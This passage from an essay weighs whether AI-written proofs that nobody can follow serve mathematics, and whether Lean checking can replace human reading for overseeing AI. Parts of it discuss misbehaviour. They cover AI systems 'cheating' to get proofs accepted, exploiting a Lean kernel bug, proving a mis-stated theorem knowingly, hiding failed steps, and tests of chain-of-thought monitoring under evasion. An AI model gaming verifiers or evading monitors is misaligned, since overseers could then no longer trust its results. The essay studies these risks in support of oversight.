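So the Lean proof can support the paper's conclusion without showing that the paper's reasoning is correct. Bastounis and colleagues write that such a check may offer no confidence in the written argument, which is a little too strong in general. If a Lean file contains a lemma with exactly the same statement as one in the paper, the lemma is true even if the paper's proof of it is wrong. A reader could then trust the lemma and check only how the paper uses it. But someone has to compare the statements first, and the two estimates here fail that comparison.

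Bastounis and colleagues argue that if a finished Lean proof were translated back into English for publication, someone would still have to check the translation. A faithful translation would describe the proof that Lean accepted, but it might be very hard to read. The English explanations beside AlphaProof's scripts also need separate checking, since the kernel checked only the code.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may define a number that doesn't exist, and no program can always detect this. Suppose an author defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers gives 0 if the set is empty, so a translation can compile without anyone noticing the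 mistake. The theorem is about all possible texts, so people can still check a particular proof, as Mao and colleagues did with Euclid's.

Leaving that check to other models has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's Lean translations and found none without a fatal error.

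Models can still help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the two Navier–Stokes estimates with the Lean code, it found each discrepancy in just over three minutes. Confirming them by hand took much longer, because a person had to follow both the paper and the code.

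## Does a correct proof that nobody can follow do what a proof is for?

A Lean proof can make a theorem certain even if nobody can follow the argument. Whether that is enough depends on what people want from a proof, and they want more than certainty. Olympiad proofs are usually short enough for one text to provide everything people want. But in 2026, AI systems began to produce research proofs that have so far provided little beyond certainty.

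### What people use proofs for

In *The role and function of proof in mathematics* (1990), the mathematics educator Michael de Villiers objected to the common classroom view that a proof only removes doubt. He argued that people also use proofs to explain why a result holds, to discover new results, to organise known results into a system, and to communicate with one another.

Even in school mathematics, a proof can remove all doubt without explaining much. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. Induction proves this, but the writer has to know the formula in advance, and the reader doesn't learn where it comes from. Another way to prove it is to write the sum twice, the second time backwards. Each of the n columns then adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). The reader can see why the formula holds and can use the same method to add up 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where each of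 the four columns gives 18, so the sum is half of 4 × 18, or 36.

De Villiers illustrates discovery with a kite. Joining the midpoints of its four sides gives a rectangle, because the sides of the inner figure are parallel to the kite's diagonals, which cross at right angles. This proof never uses the kite's equal sides, so the result holds for any quadrilateral with perpendicular diagonals. Chen's remark that sunny lines hardly matter in the first problem of IMO 2025 is a discovery of the same kind.

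The purpose of proving something nobody doubts is to organise mathematical results. For example, when two straight lines cross, the opposite angles are obviously equal. A proof shows which assumptions this depends on, so that later theorems can build on it without circular reasoning.

Reuben Hersh, in *Proving is convincing and explaining* (1993), thought a proof's purpose depends on the setting. In research, a proof has to convince qualified judges. In a classroom, students usually believe the theorem already, so a proof should show them why it is true.

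In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Fields medallist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought that producing theorems was part of the answer, but that mathematicians also need to pass on ways of thinking that don't fit easily into a written proof. According to *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), much of the mathematical community now seems to be returning to his view.

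People who quote Thurston often leave out what he was replying to. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's own work as an example, because he had announced a great insight without publishing a full proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of results and the written record. They did not deny that understanding matters, but they thought reliability set mathematics apart, and that his account might fit other sciences better because those have much weaker tools for establishing it.

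Yehuda Rav went further than Thurston in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined a machine called Pythiagora that correctly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Rav argued that it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people get new ideas from proofs. He compared proofs to the roads of a bus network and theorems to the stops. His main example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it, but the attempts had produced methods that number theorists use everywhere, and Rav valued those methods above the answer.

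### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had already argued about unreadable proofs in the case of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. This map can't contain a country with three or fewer neighbours, because you could shrink that country away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. They drew up a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements of countries and showed that the map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then verified that the map could not contain any of them, so no such map exists. The computation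 took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed the concept of proof. Earlier proofs were convincing, could in principle be written in a formal language, and were *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could go through them from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part, yet mathematicians accepted the theorem. Tymoczko concluded that their belief rested partly on an experiment, the running of a computer.

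He also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. At first Simon proves his results, but later he only announces them, and the others write "Simon says" where a proof should be. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form, and differs only in that we have evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians survey a proof to check it, and that a new way of checking therefore doesn't change what a proof is. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the computation brings in empirical evidence, but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a long hand calculation also relies on evidence that the person doing it made no mistake. The history of the four-color problem supports them. Alfred Kempe published a surveyable proof in 1879, and eleven years passed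 before Percy Heawood found the error in it.

Georges Gonthier largely answered the worry about reliability in 2005, when he completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the computer's part, in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. But people still can't follow the whole proof. Even after Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas shortened the list in 1997, it had 633 arrangements, far too many to check by hand. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and came from a wish to understand it as well as know it was true. If he was right, Gonthier settled a question that worried few mathematicians.

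Teller seems right about the word "proof", since a valid argument doesn't become invalid when it gets too long for people to follow. But this doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about trust. A mathematician who uses the four-colour theorem trusts a computer's output, and whether that is a problem depends on what the mathematician wanted the proof for.

### How the olympiad proofs fare

None of the AI systems' olympiad proofs established a new mathematical truth. The organisers have solutions before any contestant sees the problems, and the markers' guide for AlphaProof's hardest problem contained seven solutions. A correct proof from AlphaProof, OpenAI's model or Gemini therefore mainly shows that the system could solve the problem, and an ugly proof shows this as well as an elegant one. If the kernel accepts a formal proof and someone has checked the formal statement, no human needs to read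 the proof.

All three kinds of proof met Hersh's standard for research. Gowers and Myers gave AlphaProof's submissions full marks, the former medallists passed OpenAI's, and the coordinators passed Gemini's.

Whether a proof explains its result depends more on the argument than on the system that wrote it. OpenAI's clipped passage on Problem 3 explains why f(n) is a power of 2, but its coordinate proof of Problem 2 explains almost nothing about the circles. Gemini's solution to Problem 4 shows why the terms grow by a factor of 13/12, but its vectors and cosines in Problem 2 obscure the reason for one of the distances. AlphaProof's script for Problem 2 contains a good explanation, based on the number ab + 1, though it takes patience to find, while its case analysis for Problem 6 doesn't contain a good explanation.

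It is harder to tell which proofs have methods that people can reuse. Contestants already know how to use coordinates, and OpenAI's 300 lines add nothing to what they know, though in one sense the method is as reusable as any because it works on nearly every problem about lines and circles. AlphaProof trained on every proof that Lean verified, so its methods carried over to other problems even where people learned nothing from the proofs.

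Gemini's proofs communicate best of the three because readers don't have to decode private labels. A Lean script gives its theorem and definitions very precisely, but DeepMind still had people write explanations beside AlphaProof's code.

Proofs of contest problems hardly help to organise a subject, since selectors choose the problems partly because they stand alone, so the Euclid experiment is better evidence here. Li and colleagues treated every definition and proposition as a point and every citation as a link. Heath's text has 1,889 links, and getting from one point to another takes 4.26 steps on average. The proofs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have more than 4,900 links each, and the average distance falls to between 2.7 and 2.8 steps. Euclid builds in layers, with later theorems resting on a few important earlier ones, while the models link each theorem to many definitions and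 propositions. This makes it harder to see from the links which results are central to the subject. Some of the extra links are there only because the models had to list everything they used.

### Two research proofs from 2026

Olympiad proofs can't show what happens when the only proof of a result is a machine's. OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper came closer to that situation in September 2026. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the paper "is not written for humans". It doesn't mark which parts are important and which are routine, or show how an idea in one place feeds into another. He expects it to help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, also found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper.

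Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He is not a neutral judge, because he was working on the same problem and accuses OpenAI of building on his approach, which OpenAI denies. He also told NPR that he had rushed out his own AI-assisted paper and wasn't happy with the writing, though its introduction at least has the key ideas.

None of them doubted the result. Gómez-Serrano reported a consensus that it was correct because the Lean code compiled, though Bastounis and colleagues later found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the paper everywhere. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

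On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

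Two organisations behind Lean and mathlib certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers exported the proof to a form that could not run malicious code and gave it to several independent checkers. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Other tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. This is far more evidence of reliability than Tymoczko had for the four-colour computation, and it removes nearly all of the resemblance to "Simon says".

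But it did not make the proof understandable. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he hopes to simplify and explain it himself. Maynard was "super excited" but also found it "slightly unsatisfying", and said no human yet fully understands the proof.

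The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. In December it had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the institute wrote the rules in a "pre-AI era", so they don't settle whether a compiled Lean file can count as acceptance.

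Understanding AI also reports that mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. People might be able to follow his draft, but mathematicians could not yet trust it as they could the other proof, which they were unable to follow.

### The case that correctness is enough

A defense of the 17 million lines can start from the fact that only a proof makes a mathematical statement certain. Pictures, lectures and worked examples can explain or suggest ideas, but they can't rule out an exception. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who had tried only the first forty cases might strongly suspect that it is always prime.

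Some users also need only certainty from a proof. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers whose guarantee depends on a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. The test repeats a short calculation with different starting numbers. If that hypothesis is true, any number n that is not prime fails for some starting number up to 2(ln n)², a bound Eric Bach proved later. For a number with 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 repetitions. A programmer who relies on this guarantee needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but wouldn't need to understand a proof of it.

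The programmer has to know exactly which statement Lean has checked. The November 2026 certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says his argument also proves the generalized version for the functions that matter here, but the joint statement doesn't certify that.

Mathematicians also rely on results they haven't digested, as Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, takes up thousands of pages, probably more than any individual can absorb, but people cite the theorem anyway. Nguyen concludes that building on verified machine proofs adds to the mathematical toolkit. His employer makes systems that produce such proofs, but his description of mathematical practice is accurate.

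Explanation can also come later and from someone else. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten his proof, while Évariste Galois's later framework transformed algebra. The essay argues from this that understanding is the deeper goal. But the example also shows that people don't have to learn from the first proof of a theorem. On this view, a machine could supply the first proof and leave people to develop the explanation.

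### The case that it is not

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a letter titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that the AI companies' goals conflict with those of mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September.

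They mainly argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable "proxy" for finding new methods, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified. The solution of the Riemann hypothesis was valuable for this reason, since most mathematicians already believed it was true. Terence Tao, who signed the letter, had said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics. Alpöge's code may well contain a new type of mathematics, but until someone finds it, mathematicians are not much better off than they would be with Rav's machine that answers "true".

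In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes what he thinks problem solving should achieve. Someone finds a solution, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and use it in their own work, and it finally enters the textbooks, often with a better proof. Tao wants authors to publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he writes that "a proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even after formal verification. By this standard, Alpöge's argument was incomplete when he released it, although he called it complete.

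Tao doesn't think smoother prose would be enough. In human proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, so a reader knows where to slow down. An AI system may polish easy and difficult steps equally. This happened on a small scale in Gemini's solution to Problem 3, where a tidy sentence made an unneeded fact look necessary.

Explaining a proof later also requires people who have the time and a reason to do it. Tao expects AI systems to produce correct proofs faster than people can write them up, referee them or work them into a theory. A database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, many with proofs that no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

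Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. Early in his career, he quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, and some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He didn't think the subject was exhausted. He partly blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and the little credit left for anyone who came after him. In his later work on geometry, he spent much more effort helping others think the way he did, and the field grew. One person's memory of two fields can't prove a general rule, but it is a case where people left a field because correct theorems came before the understanding they might have helped develop.

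The four-colour theorem is another warning. Mathematicians had a strong motive to find a proof that people could follow, but after two decades of work they had only shortened the list of cases that a computer had to check.

The medallists' letter goes too far if it means that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, to those who mainly want to understand and value solving problems as a means. He doesn't want to tell a large group of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is wrong.

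Gowers agrees that people learn from a problem even when they fail to solve it. As a boy, he tried to prove that the difference between two consecutive cubes is never a cube. The differences between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 1, 7, 19 and 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. He found that repeating this process always turns nth powers into the constant n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n). This didn't solve his problem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it again as a student. A finished proof, even a readable one, would not have given him the same experience.

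M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appears beside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but complains that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians for how many theorems they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what these institutions asked for.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of researchers published in June 2026 and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, says that proofs both confer "the highest degree of certainty" and impart an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It suggests that journals and professional bodies might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce, and might insist on formal verification where appropriate. A Lean file could then provide the certainty,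 and a shorter human account could provide the understanding, as long as both contain the same argument.

This division of labour would suit research better than olympiad training. Students practising on an old IMO problem can look up the answer and already be sure it is right. They can't learn how to approach the next problem from the kernel's check or a coordinator's 7 out of 7, so a correct proof they can't follow is almost useless to them.

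## Must people be able to read a proof to oversee the system that wrote it?

Students read proofs to learn mathematics, but someone who oversees an AI system wants to know whether a result is right and whether they can rely on the system for its next task. A proof checker can largely settle whether the result is right, even if nobody reads the proof. It is much harder to judge from a proof, even a readable one, how the system will behave next time.

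### Three ways to check a result

Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove that

1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … + 1/n² < 1

for every whole number n from 2 upwards. A well-known proof compares each term 1/k² with 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, which equals 1/(k(k − 1)) and is therefore slightly larger. Adding up these differences gives (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/(n − 1) − 1/n). Everything cancels except 1 − 1/n, which is less than 1.

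An expert given this proof in English has to read all of it, which takes about a minute. With a long proof, the expert also has to look up the results it cites, and may get tired or accept a sentence because it sounds persuasive. Double marking in the Open Proof Corpus suggested that even an experienced judge is wrong about one time in twenty.

Some proofs are too difficult for people to check completely. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and would say only that they were 99% certain. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which lasted from 2003 to 2014. Experts have also accepted proofs that were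 wrong. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Live Science that "little linguistic issues" have led to errors in some famous papers.

But an expert reads the question in its original wording, so they are likely to notice if the proof answers a different question.

Another model can judge the same English proof in seconds, but its mark and any comments don't show which steps it actually checked. On some kinds of problem, the best model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. To establish this, however, somebody has to read a sample of the proofs, and do so again when either model changes. A system trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to write proofs that the judge accepts, whether or not they are correct. The two models may also miss the same errors if they were trained on much the same text.

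If the system writes its proof in Lean, the kernel checks each step of the proof term against fixed rules, however long or well written the proof is. But this check doesn't establish that the theorem is the one people wanted. A person still has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms, which are the assumptions the proof relies on without proving them.

### What people still have to read in Lean

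The Lean manual describes four levels of checking. At the level used in everyday work, two blue ticks beside a theorem mean that Lean's kernel has accepted its proof, taking everything the file imports as given, so the ticks can appear even if an imported theorem is unfinished.

The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard in Lean's logic. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat equivalent statements as equal, to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and to merge objects that count as the same for some purpose. If an author has left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`. Any other entry means the author assumed something without proof, or let compiled code do a calculation that the kernel didn't repeat.

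At the next level, the program lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, in case some code added a theorem without a proper check. For the strictest check, a person writes the statement in a separate file. The program comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, so that harmful code can't interfere, checks the exported proof, and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in that file.

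The manual recommends comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Most such proofs are presumably genuine, but a system that learns from Lean's checks is rewarded for getting a proof accepted by any means. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

Programs did nearly all the checking of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026) logged checks on all 175,187 files of Alpöge's code in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

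The statement of the hypothesis takes only two lines of code. The first line names it. The second is the claim that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The second line also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

This statement was already in mathlib, so Alpöge did not write it. It came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement carefully, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

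These two lines depend on other definitions. Sutherland's file contains this statement, four related ones and the library material they depend on, for a total of 51,692 declarations, compared with almost 1.5 million for the whole proof. Nobody is likely to read all 51,692 to check this statement. People trust them mainly because other mathematicians have used the same definitions to prove familiar theorems, and that work would probably have exposed a wrong definition.

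An author's own definitions don't have this history. In *MENTA v6* (2025), a thread on the Lean forum, a newcomer announced a formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user quoted a code comment labelling the proof's zeta function a stub, meaning a placeholder. Lean can check a theorem about a placeholder, but that theorem doesn't prove anything about the real zeta function.

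### A true theorem that misses the point

A statement can also go wrong when every definition in it is sound. Someone might write the claim about 1/4 + 1/9 + … like this:

```
theorem sum_lt_one (n : ℕ) :
    (∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 2 n, 1 / k^2) < 1
```

The symbol ∑ adds up the terms 1/k² for every k from 2 to n. Here n has type ℕ, so n and k are whole numbers, and Lean drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. So in Lean 1/4, 1/9 and all the other terms equal 0, and the theorem amounts to 0 + 0 + … + 0 < 1. The statement looks right, and Lean will accept a proof of it because it is true.

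In this case the intended claim is also true, but the same slip can make Lean accept a claim that people would read as false. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is 1.5 when n is 2, and it grows without limit as n increases. With whole-number division, however, every term after the first is 0, so Lean will accept a proof that the sum is never more than 1.

The author can repair the theorem by writing `(1 : ℝ) / k^2`, which makes Lean divide real numbers. The 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis doesn't need this repair because the statement compares it with the real part of s, which is already a real number in Lean.

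None of the automatic checks would catch the mistake. The list of axioms would look normal, and every independent kernel would accept the proof. Comparator would help if the AI system had written the faulty statement and a person had written a correct one, but not if the person had made the mistake.

A reader of the proof might notice that the formal statement is wrong. Someone who expects a cancelling sum and finds "every term is 0" will go back to the statement. So a readable proof can help even when nobody doubts Lean's kernel, because it shows what the theorem actually means. An easier test is to ask for a proof of something that should be false, such as that the whole sum equals 0. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is wrong.

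Mistakes like this are a particular risk for open problems, because nobody has yet proved the statement and noticed that it was too easy. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a public collection of such statements and includes a note on their accuracy. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that, even after Lean had accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were still discussing whether it answered the original question.

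### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which remains unresolved, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that Ramana Kumar's "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

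According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which should have caught this but had an unrelated bug. The kernel bug could also get a false theorem past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Lean's developers have since fixed the kernel bug.

The incident shows that a formal proof is not beyond doubt, but not that Lean often accepts invalid proofs. To exploit the bug, someone had to write unusual code that sent material directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary front end, which would have caught the problem. Someone writing a proof in good faith is very unlikely to do this by accident, but an AI system that searches for anything Lean will accept might do it, and no reader would notice it in 17 million lines.

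Independent checkers reduce this risk when they have different bugs. Lean (2026) hosts a public collection of kernels that anyone can add to, so that disagreements between them reveal bugs. The Collatz case shows that two checkers can fail together if someone looks for weaknesses in both. Several checkers written in different programming languages are harder to fool, especially if some have proofs of correctness, as two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's code do.

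### What a proof reveals about the system that wrote it

Even a flawless proof in perfect English doesn't show how the system found the argument. A system that produces the cancelling sum may have worked it out, reproduced it from a textbook, or tried fifty other comparisons first, and the text would be the same in each case. Ganesalingam and Gowers designed their program to avoid this problem, but the systems that now write olympiad proofs don't guarantee that a proof reflects how it was found.

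Readers also learn little from one proof about how often the system succeeds. If a developer publishes only the correct proofs, readers may be unable to tell a system that solves half its problems from one that solves nearly all of them.

A long record of attempts is more informative, provided it includes the failures. A system that fails on 1% of problems has only about a 5% chance of solving 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a streak that long is fairly good evidence that the system fails on less than 1% of similar problems. With a kernel, collecting such records takes little effort, and nobody has to read the proofs. But the record applies only to similar problems, and only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

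Reading a proof can help people tell whether the system that wrote it reports its own failures, which a success rate doesn't measure. In two of its attempts at USAMO 2025, o3 marked the step it couldn't justify, which shows that it sometimes reports them. When a system calls a false step "trivial", that suggests it can't be relied on to do so. Readers can use this evidence when they judge the system's next argument.

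The chain of thought is closer to a record of the search, and can contain abandoned ideas, doubts and remarks about the task. Suppose a system receives the faulty theorem about 1/k² and notices that every term is 0. The finished Lean proof would show that the theorem is trivial, but only the chain of thought could show that the system realised this was not what people wanted and went ahead anyway.

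Yet the working text may also be incomplete or misleading. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI researchers helped write called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* concluded that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that developers also need other ways to audit models. These conclusions drew mostly on tests that told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring.

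Developers may have to choose between making the final solution readable and making the system's reasoning readable. If only the final solution has to be clear, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested, readers may get better proofs but see less of how the system reached them.

### Plans, designs and policy advice

Most of what people ask AI systems to do has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. If a system recommends a transport plan or a tax change, a program can check that the figures add up, but someone has to read the reasons to judge whether the traffic forecast is sensible or the tax is fair.

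This leads to an argument for caring about the style of olympiad proofs even when their correctness is not in doubt. Developers train systems on mathematics partly because correct answers are easy to reward. If the reward doesn't depend on whether people can follow the proof, a system may learn to skip reasons, and may do the same when it writes a plan that people have to read and judge themselves because no proof kernel can check it.

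Part of this argument has support. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to arithmetic problems, its solutions became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's clipped olympiad proofs came from what the company describes as a general-purpose model, which would mean the style is not limited to specialised mathematics programs.

Extending this from mathematics to other tasks is less certain. o3 went through similar training and still gave its final answers in ordinary prose. Models in the ProofRank tests also cut most of their surplus words when asked, so developers can change at least some habits of style after training. Dropping "a" and "the" would do little harm in a transport plan. Leaving out the reason for an assumption, or writing up guesses as smoothly as calculations, would be much worse. Tuning for pleasant prose may not correct these faults, and the polish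 could even make the plan more dangerous.

The range of work a kernel can check in practice is also growing. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so people did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates the change for mathematics, starting from a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. If a page of research takes twenty times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would need 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's check took 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, but even a tenth of the total would be several years of work for one person.

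Other systems already apply Lean to engineering. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that studies a program, writes specifications for it (formal statements of what it should do) and proves theorems about it. The workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems across three real software projects and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But it wrote the specifications as well as the proofs, and if nobody reads the specifications, they can go wrong in the same way as the sum of zeros. A theorem that the autopilot always returns a valid command is of little use if the definition of "valid" allows commands that would crash the drone.

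Proofs may also cover only part of a design. *Who watches the watchers* reports on tests of a file-compression program, parts of which had been verified in Lean. The tests found one bug in a part the proofs didn't cover and another in the software that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. A reader would have to know what the proofs leave out, which the proofs themselves don't show.

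### The case for checkers over readers

People who favour checkers can reply that reading was never a very safe way to oversee proofs. The expert Kepler referees could not finish checking the proof in four years, while nanoda checked the whole exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 28 minutes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that Lean makes a good referee of AI-generated proofs because it works so differently from the models. A language model makes statistical judgments, while the kernel applies rules literally.

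People can also study a checker much more thoroughly than they can study each new proof, and that work improves every later check rather than mostly raising confidence in a single proof. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can check all of mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. Because the checker is written in Lean itself, people can prove things about it, and Carneiro proved parts of the kernel correct in this way.

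The recent formal proof of Fermat's last theorem shows how much reading machine checking can save. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard, who had led a human project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it.

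This case for checkers is convincing when the question is whether a result is right. Where a kernel is available, people should spend their limited time on the statement, the definitions and the axioms, and read the proof mainly to check that the statement means what they think. The case is much weaker for transport plans and tax advice, because it depends on someone having already turned the question into a precise statement. It is also no reason to trust the system on a different kind of task.

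### Evidence that could settle the matter

Researchers could compare ways of checking a result by giving three groups the same claims and the same number of hours. One group would read English proofs, another would work from a model judge's reports, and the third would see only the Lean statements, definitions and axioms of proofs the kernel had accepted. Some English proofs would contain an invalid step, and some claims, in all three groups, would have a valid proof of the wrong statement. The kernel should exclude nearly all invalid steps, so the main measure would be how many wrong statements each group missed. If the Lean group missed many more than the English group, proofs would need to be readable even where a kernel exists.

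A different experiment could test whether habits of style carry over from proofs to plans. A developer could train two copies of a model on olympiad problems, rewarding one only for correctness and the other also for proofs that people can follow. Both would then write plans from briefs that contained a hidden false assumption. If reviewers found the resulting flaws equally often in both sets of plans, developers would have little reason to train for readable proofs as a safety measure. If reviewers found them more often in the second set, the developer would still have to weigh that gain against any loss in accuracy, such as the one Kirchner and colleagues measured on arithmetic.

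An experiment could also measure how much people learn about a system by reading its proofs. One group of experts would read ten proofs and then predict which of the system's next hundred tasks, some of them outside mathematics, it would get wrong. A second group would make the same predictions knowing only the system's success rate. Unless the first group's predictions were clearly better, a readable proof would be a poor reason to trust the system with anything beyond the theorem proved.
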